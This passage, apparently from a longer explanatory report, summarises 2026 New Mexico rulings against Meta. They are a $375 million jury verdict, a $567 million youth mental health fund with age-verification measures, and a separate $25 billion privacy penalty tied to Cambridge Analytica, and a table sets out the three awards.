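In March, the jury awarded $375 million, compared with the roughly $2 billion the state had suggested. In a second phase, Judge Bryan Biedscheid heard a public nuisance claim without a jury. On 6 August, he ordered Meta to pay another $567 million into a fund for young people's mental health. Maruf (2026), in *New Mexico judge orders Meta to pay $567 million*, reports that he compared Meta's conduct to pollution in his ruling. The comparison explains the remedy, since a polluter may have to pay to clean up a river even if nobody can trace specific harms to it.

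The $567 million includes $420 million for treatment, according to The Piñon Post's *NM judge slaps Meta with $567M child safety fund* (2026). The judge found that Meta's platforms were a "significant contributing factor" in a mental health crisis among the state's young people. This finding is closer to K.G.M.'s case than the March verdict was because it concerns causation, though in a whole population rather than one person.

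Judge Biedscheid also ordered safety measures that will apply for five years (Sinkewicz, 2026, *New Mexico court orders Meta to pay $567M, overhaul teen protections*). Meta must make it easier to report users under 13, set up a portal where schools can flag their accounts, and try within two years to build a model that is better at identifying them. But he refused to make Meta change its algorithms because he thought this might conflict with Section 230 and the First Amendment. He also did not make Meta give up end-to-end encryption, a possibility that had worried both critics and supporters of the March verdicts.

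His caution about algorithms is consistent with Judge Kuhl's decision not to let the jury rule on recommendations. His measures on age do not closely match her rulings, because she had held that Section 230 bars liability for weak age checks. Meta says it will appeal.

The $25 billion penalty reported in October comes from a different New Mexico case, which did not concern addiction. That case began with Cambridge Analytica, the political consulting firm that harvested Facebook users' data to target advertisements during the 2016 election. In September 2026, a jury found that Meta had misled users about misinformation, hate speech and their data, and counted 43,899,720 violations of the same Unfair Practices Act.

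The maximum penalty was $5,000 a violation, or about $219 billion in total. On 21 October, Judge Francis Mathew reduced it to $25 billion, or roughly $570 a violation. According to Hendricks (2026), in *'No corporation is too powerful'*, the debt grows by 15% a year until Meta pays. Meta says it will appeal this judgment too.

| Date in 2026 | Case | Decided by | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 March | Child safety, consumer protection claim | Jury | $375 million |
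| 6 August | Child safety, public nuisance claim | Judge Biedscheid | $567 million |
| 21 October | Facebook privacy and Cambridge Analytica | Judge Mathew, after a jury verdict | $25 billion |
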